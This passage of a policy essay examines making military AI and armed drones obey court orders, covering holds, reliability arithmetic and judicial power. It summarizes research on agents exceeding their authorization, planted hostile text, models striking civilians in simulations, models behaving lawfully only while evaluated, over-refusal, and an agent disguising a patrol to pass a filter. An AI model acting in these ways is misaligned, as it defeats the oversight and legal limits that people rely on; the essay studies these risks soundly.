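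How much this matters depends on how quickly the higher courts respond. The justices overruled Douglas in about six hours, but the appeals court took 16 days to stay Immergut's first order. Sixteen days without patrols over Portland would have done the military little harm. Losing an air defence system for that long would be far worse, so Congress could require such weapons to obey court orders only when they come from an appeals court.

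### Operations that end before a judge can rule

Military AI systems may finish an action before any court has ruled on it. Lawfare's research agenda warns that fast, coordinated AI systems could leave injured people with only the remedies available afterwards, which are harder to obtain against the federal government and may be completely inadequate.

Courts can act quickly, but only up to a point. Immergut issued her second order within a day of the California troops' arrival. The justices took only hours in 1973, but Douglas complained that just a few of his colleagues had seen his opinion before the Court overruled him. The agenda suggests giving judges AI tools, which might speed up the reading, but a judge still needs to hear from both sides. Drones that can search a neighbourhood in twenty minutes will usually finish before the lawyers have contacted each other.

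The alternative is to slow some operations down. Judges already build delays into their orders for the government, as Judd did when he gave it two days to seek a stay. A notice period would give the other side a similar chance to go to court. Congress could, for example, require the government to notify a state 48 hours before beginning armed drone patrols there, and the planning agent would refuse to start them until that time had passed.

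Once somebody had gone to court, an automatic hold would stop the agent from beginning or expanding the operation until the judge ruled or a fixed period ran out. In Portland, Immergut heard arguments on October 3 and ruled the next afternoon, about four hours after the nine military police arrived. VanLandingham saw no emergency that justified sending them before the ruling. A hold of 36 hours from the start of the hearing would have kept them away.

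It would be better for a hold to require a judge's signature than to begin whenever somebody files a lawsuit. A duty judge could grant a hold of, say, 24 hours without deciding who was right, much as appeals courts use administrative stays. The agent could treat the hold as an ordinary prohibition with an early expiry time. A hold triggered by filing alone would be far too easy to abuse, because anyone who could pay the filing fee could ground a unit, and a group of friends could file one suit after another. It would also require the machine to obey a plaintiff, when the argument for this design depends on obeying judgments.

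Advance notice is harder to reconcile with secrecy. The police can't announce a hostage rescue two days ahead, and a military commander can't warn an enemy. For some domestic operations, the government could notify a judge under seal instead of the public. Others would need an emergency exception, which a named official would have to sign and a judge could review afterwards. Presidents tend to stretch such exceptions, and Lawfare's agenda lists "reflexive and pervasive use of emergency declarations" among the long-term trends that have weakened checks on the executive. In a war abroad, notice periods would be unworkable for nearly all operations.

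If an operation can't wait, its planners could still put the irreversible steps last. An agent scheduling a deportation flight could assemble the passengers and fuel the aircraft, but refuse to let the flight leave the country until six hours after notifying the passengers' lawyers. If a judge took five hours to rule, the passengers would still be within the court's reach.

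## Could AI systems do this reliably, and what would it cost in war?

A planning agent that tracks court orders has to read an injunction, notice when a later ruling changes it, recognise which flights it forbids, and keep refusing those flights when the commander insists. Researchers have tested versions of all these skills, but mostly on civilian tasks and often with models that are now at least a year old.

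### Reading rulings that change other rulings

Language models have become much better at legal reading. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading set of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead, because test questions may leak into a model's training data and because law differs from place to place.

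Recognizing that one ruling has overturned another is harder. *LegalBench* (2023) includes an early test in which a model reads a short passage and decides whether it overrules a previous decision. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions and asked which earlier cases each decision had overruled. In all 236 pairs of cases, the later court explicitly said it was overruling the earlier case. The median decision ran to about 17,600 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct answer 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. None of the other three models got above 34%.

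Some wrong answers named only one of several overruled cases. If a court suspended two orders in one ruling, a planning agent that made this mistake would update one entry in its ledger and miss the other. Other wrong answers named a case that the decision mentioned but did not overrule, or one that did not appear in it.

The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time but wrongly answered "false" 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 42% of the time, mainly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. For a drone unit, answering "unknown" is safer than wrongly answering "false", because the agent can then pause and ask a lawyer.

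Current models would probably do better. An injunction is also usually much shorter than a Supreme Court opinion, and its modern language helps. GPT-5 found the overruled cases 82% of the time for decisions since 1954, but only 35% for those before 1882. The study did not cover stays. With signed notices from the court clerk, the agent could skip most of this reading.

### Applying a rule to new facts

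Models do well on written questions about military rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4%. The worst model in the published results, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1%, while guessing would score about 33%.

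When choosing open-source models, Johns and colleagues focused on small ones because armed forces may need software that responds quickly and runs on equipment in the field. The model aboard a drone may therefore read a court order less accurately than the best laboratory model. A larger model at headquarters could read the order instead and send the drone only a list of forbidden acts.

A model that knows a rule may still break it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions over many turns. All three models attacked civilian targets, including GPT-4o, which had tied for first place on the written questions. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm in later turns than in early ones.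 All three models are old, but this drift suggests that a model might not keep obeying a court order for weeks.

*Evaluating Contextual Illegality* comes closer to the situation an injunction creates. It tested models on routine office tasks that become unlawful because of other events. Editing a document is normally lawful, for example, but may not be once an investigation is pending. An injunction can likewise forbid a patrol that was lawful the day before. The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones, though others varied a lot. This is probably the most encouraging result for AI that obeys courts, but it rests on four scenarios from corporate law.

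Other agents have done much worse. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that average legal compliance rose only from 31% to 44%, apparently after the agents were told to comply. The best model reached 70%. The agents also did things their makers' usage policies prohibit, at rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. The Pentagon therefore could not rely on adding a sentence about court orders to an agent's instructions, and its choice of model would matter a great deal.

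### When the commander insists

In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios in which somebody wanted help to gain or abuse power. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. In one case, Grok helped design a court reform that would end judges' independence while appearing to modernise the courts.

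The results changed when Hall asked for ordinary edits to computer code. All five models complied almost every time, even though the surrounding program's authoritarian purpose was plain. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database. By analogy, a planning agent might refuse to "continue the patrols despite the judge" but agree to shorten the battery changes on route 7, even though route 7 is the banned patrol. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of those scores against human ratings.

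In one *ABench* (2026) question, a governor asks a police captain to support security checks on voters in border counties. The request is unconstitutional, and the model has to say whether it agrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 for refusing, two other models scored 81 and 57, and the rest scored 0. One question based on Chinese law can't establish much, but it shows that an appeal to national security can mislead several models.

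Models can also defer too much to rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model set-ups on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, often after discussing the reason for disregarding the rule.

Deferring to anything that resembles a rule would partly suit a system that treats judgments as binding, since *Walker* requires people to obey even a doubtful injunction until a court lifts it. But a commander could also invent a regulation that forbids the drones to land. The model would then have two conflicting rules and no sound way to choose between them, so its designers would have to specify that the court's order comes first.

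### Ordinary pressure and hostile text

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed the authority their users give them. They collected 44 real cases, such as an agent that was supposed to read a forum for advice but posted there in the user's name. From these they built 286 tasks and ran each one in 24 configurations of four recent models, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

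The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version contained hostile text, planted in the agent's working material to make it exceed its authority or misjudge the limits of that authority. The other version contained only the pressures an agent meets in everyday work.

| Model | Overstepped under hostile text | Overstepped under ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
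| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

Both versions put some pressure on the agent, so these figures do not show how much of the overstepping the hostile text caused. They do suggest that protecting a planning agent from planted text would not be enough, because a backlog of flight requests might make it overstep more often than an enemy's message would.

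Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped their limits in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This may not carry over to the drone unit, because the simulated user in these tests wanted the limits respected and refused anything outside them, whereas the commander wants the patrol to go ahead. That is a reason to send doubtful flights to the government lawyer instead of the commander.

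In other respects, passing the tests may be harder than obeying an injunction. The limits on the agents were often only implied, while a judge has to say in reasonable detail what is forbidden. The researchers also left every forbidden action technically possible, to see what the agents would do without barriers.

### What a rule without exceptions demands

Even a small error rate adds up. Suppose an injunction lasts 14 days and the planning agent makes 50 decisions a day that could violate it, or 700 in all. If each decision has a chance p of causing a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation is

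1 − (1 − p)⁷⁰⁰

If p is 1%, a violation is almost certain. To keep the overall chance of a violation to 1%, p would have to be about one in 70,000.

Testers would need around 210,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent is this reliable. This follows from a general rule that if an agent makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The agents in the authorisation study failed about 1,300 times in 6,864 trials.

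Passing such a test might not prove that a model is reliable either. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that a capable model may detect when people are evaluating it, behave lawfully during the evaluation and act differently once they stop watching. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) similarly warns that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how models behave in use. An army could reduce this problem by holding unannounced drills, in which a court sends a real signed order to a working unit. If the model can't tell a drill from a genuine dispute, it can't choose to behave lawfully only in drills.

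A better response is to use the model only to read each order once and list the acts it forbids. A lawyer can check that list in a few minutes. A filter like Arkin's can then compare every flight with the list, and a commander's arguments cannot change the result.

The filter needs accurate information about each flight. If it relied on the agent's description, the agent could get a patrol approved by calling it a battery test. The filter should instead use things that sensors can measure, such as the drone's location and whether its camera is recording. It would still misjudge borderline cases when an order is vague, so no designer could truthfully promise perfect obedience. But for a clear ban on flying over a mapped area, this design could probably come much closer than a language model on its own.

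### Hesitation and trust in combat

Soldiers have good reason to dislike software that refuses. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions that US Army veterans had written and expected models to refuse. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of them and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military language models, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that such models must never refuse a legitimate question. Refusals are still a real problem. Johns and colleagues found few in their own test, but warn that they tend to concentrate in high-stakes questions, such as whom a soldier may attack.

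These refusals come from training that makes models avoid violent subjects. Johns and colleagues think words such as "engage" trigger some of the refusals. A system can obey court judgments without this avoidance, answering every question about weapons and still refusing a specific patrol because a court order forbids it. A computer can compare a planned flight with a short list in a tiny fraction of a second, so the check itself would not slow anyone down in a firefight.

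False stops are a more serious danger. Suppose a unit flies 100 missions a day and its software wrongly blocks one in a thousand. The commander will see about 36 mistaken stops a year, but he may go his whole career without receiving a genuine injunction. He will reasonably conclude that a refusal means a malfunction, and he may look for a way around the software or use older equipment. The permission rule helps because when no order is in force, the list contains nothing for a flight to match, so the software should never block a mission on legal grounds. When it does block one, it should show the commander the order and the paragraph it is applying.

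Grimal and Pollard consider a broader version of the objection, that a machine that refuses orders might add to what the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz called "friction", the mishaps and mistakes that separate real war from war on paper. They think refusals could reduce friction overall by catching human errors. They even expect that the duty to take precautions in an attack will oblige future commanders to use such machines and respect their refusals. Their argument does little to support obedience to courts, because it concerns mistakes such as hitting the wrong target, and a commander who continues a banned patrol usually does so knowingly.

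### The right to refuse and human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons want humans to keep control of them. Under the permission rule, a machine that can refuse its commander conflicts with that aim less than it seems to, because a human must still authorise every use of force, and the order that prevents it comes from another human, the judge. But a refusal can get people killed, as it would if an air defence battery stopped firing under attack, and the officer would then have lost control of something important.

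Court orders would not remove the objection to autonomous weapons that Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) raise in *Programmed to Obey*. They accept for the sake of argument that these weapons might follow the law of war better than soldiers do. But that law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets without requiring them to, so a soldier can hold fire out of mercy. A weapon that always uses as much force as the law allows removes that choice, which Shany and Shereshevsky regard as fundamental to human dignity.

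A weapon that obeyed courts would have one more limit on its use of force, but within that limit it would be just as relentless. An injunction against a patrol also can't replace mercy towards one frightened man in a street, because no judge would know about him in time. If Shany and Shereshevsky are right, obedience to courts should supplement human control over each attack, and a military should not offer it as a reason to remove the human.

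Critics of AI that only advises people worry that officers will defer too readily to its recommendations. A feature that blocks illegal patrols could make this worse. If the system didn't refuse a plan, an officer might take that as proof that the plan was legal, when it would mean only that no listed court had forbidden it.

### Lawsuits, rivals and allies

An enemy who can't forge a court order might try to win a real one by funding sympathetic plaintiffs in several courts, hoping that one judge grounds the drones for a week. This worry is reasonable, especially if the strictest order governs until a higher court acts. But American judges have been very reluctant to interfere with fighting abroad, and even the Cambodia injunction was in force for only about six hours.

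The same order would bind the commander even if his drones had no such feature. If he would have obeyed it promptly, the feature makes little difference to him. It constrains him more if he would have delayed or disobeyed, but a military can hardly complain in public about losing time it would have gained by defying a court. It can fairly complain about mistakes, forged orders and losing any chance to explain to the judge that stopping at that moment would get people killed. A good stopping plan would deal with part of the last complaint.

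Rivals would not have to accept the same limits. If a court order could stop one side's drones in the middle of a campaign, a rival without that limit would have an advantage and could time an attack to follow the ruling. The disadvantage would exist only while an order was in force, so for most units in most wars it would be close to zero. But generals also plan for unlikely disasters, and they may find even a small chance of losing air cover during an invasion unacceptable.

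Allies might have similar doubts. A Polish battalion that depended on American drones would not want a judge in California to be able to ground them. The United States could tell its allies which courts' orders count and keep crewed aircraft ready to replace the drones. That would cost money, and some allies might still prefer to buy drones that only they control.

### Obeying courts only at home

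Limiting the rule to deployments inside the country would avoid most of these problems. Concerns about rivals and allies matter much less when drones are patrolling a city like Portland, and there is usually time to land them safely. Courts have also recently used this power over domestic deployments. The orders in Oregon, Los Angeles and Illinois all concerned troops in American cities.

The main exception is defence against an attack on the country itself. An air defence battery outside Washington is a domestic deployment, but shutting it down could be as dangerous as shutting down one at the front. For such systems, the rule could require an order from an appeals court.

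The rule's boundary would need a careful definition. The government based the Alien Enemies Act deportations on a wartime statute, so the rule should not lapse whenever a president calls an operation a war. A geographic boundary is harder to dispute. But a deportation flight begins at home and ends abroad, and an agent that stopped obeying courts at the border would ignore an order to turn back. An operation that began in the country should therefore remain under the rule until it ends. An agent that breaks into computers may have no clear location, so the rule would have to depend on where its targets are.

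Somebody would also have to switch the feature on when drones came home from a war. If a busy technician forgot, the mistake might go unnoticed until a drone ignored an injunction. It would be safer to leave the feature on by default and let it switch off only when the drones are outside the country and two officials have signed for the change. An operator could still try to feed a drone a false position, so engineers would need a second way to check its location.

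A domestic rule would not help in a case like the bombing of Cambodia. Judd's injunction would still have depended on how fast the Pentagon passed it on, and the villagers being bombed had no other court to turn to. Courts have issued few such orders, so a rule that applied abroad would rarely have made a difference. That could change if armed AI made foreign operations cheaper and easier to begin without Congress, because more of them might then end up in court.

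## Would it give judges command of an army?

Even if the military used the feature only at home, a judge could ground armed machines without any official agreeing to carry out the order. Supporters of the design want this, but critics can reply that judges have such wide powers partly because they need officials to agree to carry out their orders.

Federal judges are unelected and hold office for life. They decide what vague phrases in the Constitution and in old statutes mean, and voters who dislike a constitutional ruling can't reverse it at the next election. Hamilton thought this safe because courts were weak. One of his opponents, writing as Brutus, warned that judges could declare statutes void, and that in this respect their power would be "superior to that of the legislature" (quoted in Vanberg, *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*).

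Armed machines that obeyed judgments would undermine Hamilton's argument. Today a judge who ordered something outrageous would need lawyers to pass the order on and officers to carry it out, and at some point they would refuse. A planning agent would apply a ruling that nearly every lawyer thought absurd as promptly as one they all thought obvious. Judges would notice, and those who had ordered only what they expected people to obey might begin to order more.

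### Courts that expect defiance

Political scientists have studied whether judges hold back when they expect officials to ignore their rulings. One of Vanberg's examples is a 1995 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a Bavarian rule requiring a crucifix in elementary school classrooms. The state's premier vowed that the crucifixes would stay. Bavaria's parliament then passed a new rule that still put a cross in every classroom but offered a compromise to parents with genuine objections.

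Judges who have seen this happen can plan for it. In a simple model of their choice, a government starts an operation that may be unlawful. If somebody sues, the court either allows the operation or forbids it. If the court forbids it, the government either obeys or carries on. If the government carries on and the public finds out, the public may punish it.

Suppose the government gains b by carrying on, the public notices with probability q, and its punishment costs the government c. The government defies the court if

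b > q × c

Politicians therefore gain most from defying a court when few people are watching. *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics* (Staton and Moore, 2011) reports that Vanberg emphasizes this point. In his account, public pressure can make politicians comply only if people can see what the dispute is about and how it ended.

The court has to guess what the government will do. Let p be the chance that the government obeys, g the good that an obeyed ruling would do in the court's eyes, and d the damage to its authority if the government ignores it. A court that believes the operation is unlawful forbids it only if

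p × g > (1 − p) × d

If defiance does twice as much damage as obedience does good, p, the chance of obedience, has to be above two-thirds for the court to rule against the operation. At even odds, the court would look for a reason to let the operation continue. *Pushing boundaries* cites research by Vanberg suggesting that the German court holds back when the public would probably not notice defiance, which fits this prediction.

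*Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law* (Carrubba and Gabel, 2013) uses an invented example to show how much this caution can hide. A government breaks its obligations 90 times and would obey a ruling against it in only five of those cases. Plaintiffs recognise that 80 of the cases are hopeless and don't bring them. The court hears the remaining ten. It foresees defiance in four and rules for the government. It rules against the government in the other six, and the government obeys five times. An observer would see the government obey five of six adverse rulings, although it got away with 85 of its 90 violations.

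Carrubba and Gabel also describe a real case that may fit the pattern. In 2003 France decided to bail out Alstom, which employed about 30,000 French citizens, without first consulting the European Commission as EU law required. The Commission called the plan illegal but never took France to court. It approved a version of the bailout the following May, when the first round of support was nearly over. The Commission may have doubted that France would obey a ruling, though regulators also settle cases for other reasons.

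Their model concerns international courts, which have no police to enforce rulings against states. Staton and Moore argue that domestic courts have much the same problem when they rule against their own government, because the government would have to enforce the ruling against itself.

A machine that always obeyed would raise p to 1 for the operations it carries out. The right-hand side of the court's condition would fall to zero, so the court would forbid whatever it believed unlawful. People who had not sued before would have a reason to. But a government that expected to lose in court would have less reason to start an unlawful operation, so courts could become much more powerful while issuing fewer injunctions.

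The model supports the critics' prediction that judges would become bolder, but it doesn't show that bolder judges would be worse. In Carrubba and Gabel's example, every case that the plaintiffs dropped involved a real violation. The critics are thinking of a judge who misreads the law but holds back because she expects defiance. Fear of defiance discourages both correct and mistaken rulings, and the model can't show which kind is more common in disputes about armed force.

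Machines would not remove every restraint on judges either. A commander could still send soldiers on foot, and Staton and Moore note that governments can also pressure courts through court budgets and the rules for removing judges. American judges often defer to the president anyway when he invokes national security or an emergency. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, traces this habit from the Civil War to the present and finds only a few exceptions, such as the steel seizure case. Judges who defer because they think the president knows more about war would have no reason to stop.

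### What the rule of law already requires

Defenders of the design can answer that courts are supposed to be able to count on obedience. Staton and Moore call a court powerful if it reaches its own view of the law without outside pressure (autonomy) and can make the state comply with rulings it dislikes (effectiveness). Without effectiveness, they write, an autonomous court "borders on being irrelevant to political outcomes". The commander of the drone unit already has a legal duty to obey an injunction, so a machine that stops when a judge orders it to takes away only his ability to break the law.

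Defiance is also a poor check on bad rulings, because the officials who lost the case decide when to use it. They have an interest in thinking the judge was wrong. In about half of the lawsuits in which the Associated Press counted violations, no higher court had sided with the officials.

The reply is persuasive about deliberate defiance, but officials also apply orders with some common sense, and perfect obedience would remove that too. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI discussed evidence that people chafe at perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh criminal penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor offences, so software that caught every offence would make the law more severe than Congress intended. A judge who words an injunction broadly may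 likewise be assuming that officers will apply it sensibly. Judges could learn to write narrower orders for machines, but badly drafted ones would probably harm some units first.

O'Keefe and colleagues add that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. That argument applies better to citizens who break an unjust law and accept the consequences than to a government department, which can appeal or ask Congress to change the law.

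AI may also strengthen the president, and the courts' new power should be weighed against that. Rozenshtein, who worked in the Justice Department, remembers a bureaucracy too large and scattered for anyone to fully control. He expects AI to change this by inserting the president's preferences directly into decisions throughout the executive branch. This is a forecast, and he was arguing for it in a public lecture. But if he is even partly right, drones that don't obey courts would obey only the president, with few reluctant officers left to slow him down.

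### One judge, or a panel drawn by lot

O'Keefe and colleagues fear that letting one district judge change how every law-following AI interprets the law would magnify that judge's peculiar views and honest mistakes. The pressure on judges to use this power would grow as AI agents did more important work. A machine that obeys only judgments is less exposed to this risk, but an injunction against the Secretary of Defense could still cover every drone under his authority.

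They suggest that a panel of district judges, drawn at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these systems. They don't say how many judges should sit on it. Their precedent is the three-judge panel that Congress prescribed for certain election cases, because such cases need an unusual degree of public acceptance.

Suppose, for illustration, that each judge would wrongly block a lawful operation 5% of the time, independently of the others. If opponents of the operation could try 50 judges one after another, the chance that at least one would block it is

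1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92%. A three-judge panel that decides by majority would make the mistake only about 0.7% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for three relays that each miss 5% of genuine orders. Most of the improvement comes from taking away the choice of judge. A single judge drawn at random would err 5% of the time, and the two extra judges reduce that to 0.7%. The plaintiffs must also get only one draw. If 50 groups could each ask for a new panel, the chance of at least one wrongful injunction would climb back to about 30%, so every suit over the same operation should go to the same panel.

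Real judges' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because judges read the same precedents and often the same briefs, and if the military keeps crucial evidence secret, none of them will see it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that nine lawful operations out of ten are so clear that no judge gets them wrong, while the tenth is so confusing that each judge's ruling is effectively a coin toss. Each judge still errs 5% of the time on average. But the panel now errs 5% of the time too, because a majority of three coin tosses is no more reliable than a single toss. The plaintiffs with 50 judges to try do worse than before, since they can win wrongly only in the confusing cases, or about 10% of the time.

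The panel is much more useful against eccentric judges. If one judge in 20 would block every operation and the rest never made mistakes, a random panel would go wrong only about 0.7% of the time. The lottery's benefit therefore depends on whether judges tend to make the same mistakes, which we can't determine from the illustrative 5%.

Three judges from different states would also need time to convene, even by video. A duty judge's 24-hour hold could cover that time, if that judge was also drawn at random. One judge would then briefly have power over the unit, but the plaintiffs would not have picked that judge.

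### Honduras, Pakistan and Zimbabwe

Drawing judges by lot does little good if most of them have taken a side in a struggle for power. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras went ahead with a poll on rewriting the constitution, even though the courts had ruled against it. The Supreme Court issued a warrant for his arrest. Soldiers seized him at his home and flew him out of the country, which the warrant did not authorise.

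Under the permission rule, a court order can only remove options from a machine, so the court could not have used its warrant to send an armed drone to the president's house. The generals could have sent one, because they commanded the machine. The machine would have refused to help expel him only if a court had forbidden the expulsion, and the court that wanted him arrested was unlikely to do that in time.

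A court in that position could also do harm with a prohibition. If it had forbidden the machines guarding the president from interfering with his arrest, they would have stood aside. The permission rule keeps judges from launching an attack, but an order that stops only one side's machines can still determine who wins.

In 1997, Pakistan's chief justice, Sajjad Ali Shah, was in a bitter dispute with Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, and a crowd of Sharif's supporters stormed the Supreme Court building. Shah asked the army for protection, but it did not help him. Other judges on his court turned against him, and he lost his position.

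A stop-only machine would not have protected the court either, because guarding a building requires action, and this is a real drawback of the design. A machine that carried out judges' commands might have held back the crowd, but it would also have given Shah armed force to use in a quarrel with his own colleagues. Judges of the same court issued conflicting orders during the dispute, so telling a machine simply to trust "the Supreme Court" would not have settled which orders counted.

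In Zimbabwe, the army took control of the capital in November 2017 and confined President Robert Mugabe to his home. No judge banned the deployment, so machines that responded only to injunctions would have had nothing to obey. If a judge had banned it on the first morning, the machines would have stopped, and the generals would have had to rely on soldiers. But a judge would have needed courage to issue that ban with armed vehicles in the streets, and the High Court judge who ruled after Mugabe resigned found that the army had acted lawfully.

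The stop-only design would therefore have prevented a court from using the machines to seize a president or to defend itself, but it would not have stopped the generals in Honduras or Zimbabwe, because no court forbade what they did.

Rosalind Dixon and David Landau, who compare constitutional law across countries, use the term "abusive judicial review" for rulings that help would-be autocrats undermine democracy. In the weaker form, judges uphold what the ruler has already done. In the stronger form, they remove an obstacle for him, such as a limit on presidential terms. A military AI that obeys courts only when they order it to stop would not protect against the weaker form, because a compliant court would issue no such order. The stronger form would become more dangerous if judges could also disarm the machines of people who resisted the ruler.

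### Limits on the judges

Expiry dates would make judges reconsider their orders. If each order lapsed after 14 days unless a panel renewed it, the plaintiffs would have to keep showing why the unit should stay on the ground. This would limit the damage from an ordinary mistake, but not from a court that had joined a coup, because grounding the president's guards for one night might be enough for the coup to succeed.

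A fast appeal would correct an eccentric judge sooner. The appeals court took 16 days to stay Immergut's first order in Oregon, and a rule could require it to decide within two days. A faster appeal would not help if the judges on the higher courts were the problem, because they would also overturn good rulings faster.

Legislators may also be able to overrule the judges, though an ordinary statute can't reverse a ruling based on the Constitution. Breyer's injunction in Los Angeles rested on a statute that lets Congress make exceptions, so Congress could authorise the patrols and the government could then ask him to lift the injunction. The agent should obey it until he does, because a legislature might rewrite a law just to get round a ruling, as Bavaria's did.

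For emergencies, Congress could create a separate power to release the machines from a particular order for 30 days. Human officials would still have to obey the order. Letting a simple majority use this power would be risky, because a president whose party controlled Congress could have the machines released from inconvenient injunctions. Requiring a two-thirds vote in both houses would make the power harder to abuse, but the vote might come too late in a real attack.

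Published logs would help restrain both judges and commanders. The government could list every order that reached a machine, every flight the machine refused and every use of an override, and delay publishing details that would help an enemy. Vanberg's account suggests this matters because voters can't punish defiance they never hear about. Voters could also see which judges kept grounding units without good reason. Staton and Moore report that public support for courts depends partly on people believing that courts act fairly. But a judge with life tenure can tolerate being unpopular, so public criticism might take years to have any effect.

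Only one of these safeguards, limiting courts to prohibitions, works without anyone's good faith once the AI is running. Even with that limit, a court could disarm one side. The other safeguards depend on judges, legislators or voters who are still willing to use them.

### The temptation to capture the courts

If judgments could stop armed machines, people who wanted to control those machines would care more about who the judges were. A president who could no longer ignore a ruling, for example, would have a stronger reason to appoint judges who wouldn't issue it. Governments already choose judges partly for political reasons. Staton and Moore cite research finding that left-leaning governments, and governments that hoped to join the European Union, were more likely to appoint activist judges to the European Court of Human Rights.

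Capturing the courts would help different people in different ways. A sitting president who controlled the courts would face no injunctions, so his drones would obey only him, as they would if they had never been built to obey courts. His rivals could use captured courts to ground his drones but not to launch any. The most dangerous group would be one that controlled both the courts and part of the armed forces, because its judges could disarm the rest of the forces.

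A government could also decide which units have to obey. Vanberg describes how Russia's regional governments routinely ignored the Constitutional Court. In 2001 President Vladimir Putin pushed through a law that set strict deadlines for compliance, but its penalties applied only to the regions, not to federal institutions. An American president could do something similar by requiring the feature in the states' National Guard drones but not in federal ones. Court orders would then restrain only the forces the president trusted least. Congress could prevent this by requiring the feature in every armed unit operating inside the country.

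Captured judges don't always stay loyal. Staton and Moore describe research by Gretchen Helmke on Argentina, whose Supreme Court ruled against the military junta in the early 1980s. Helmke argues that when a regime looks unstable, judges may turn against it to keep their jobs under the next one. That is somewhat reassuring, but such judges may wait until the regime is already weak, which doesn't help people who needed an injunction earlier.

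Politicians may be most willing to strengthen courts when they are unsure of keeping power. Staton and Moore call this an insurance logic, since a party that expects to lose office wants judges who can restrain its successor. If it expects to stay in office, it has more to gain from choosing the judges. Congress would therefore have the best chance of passing fair rules on the random panels and control of the list of trusted courts while neither party is confident of winning the next election. It would be wise to do so before the military buys the drones.
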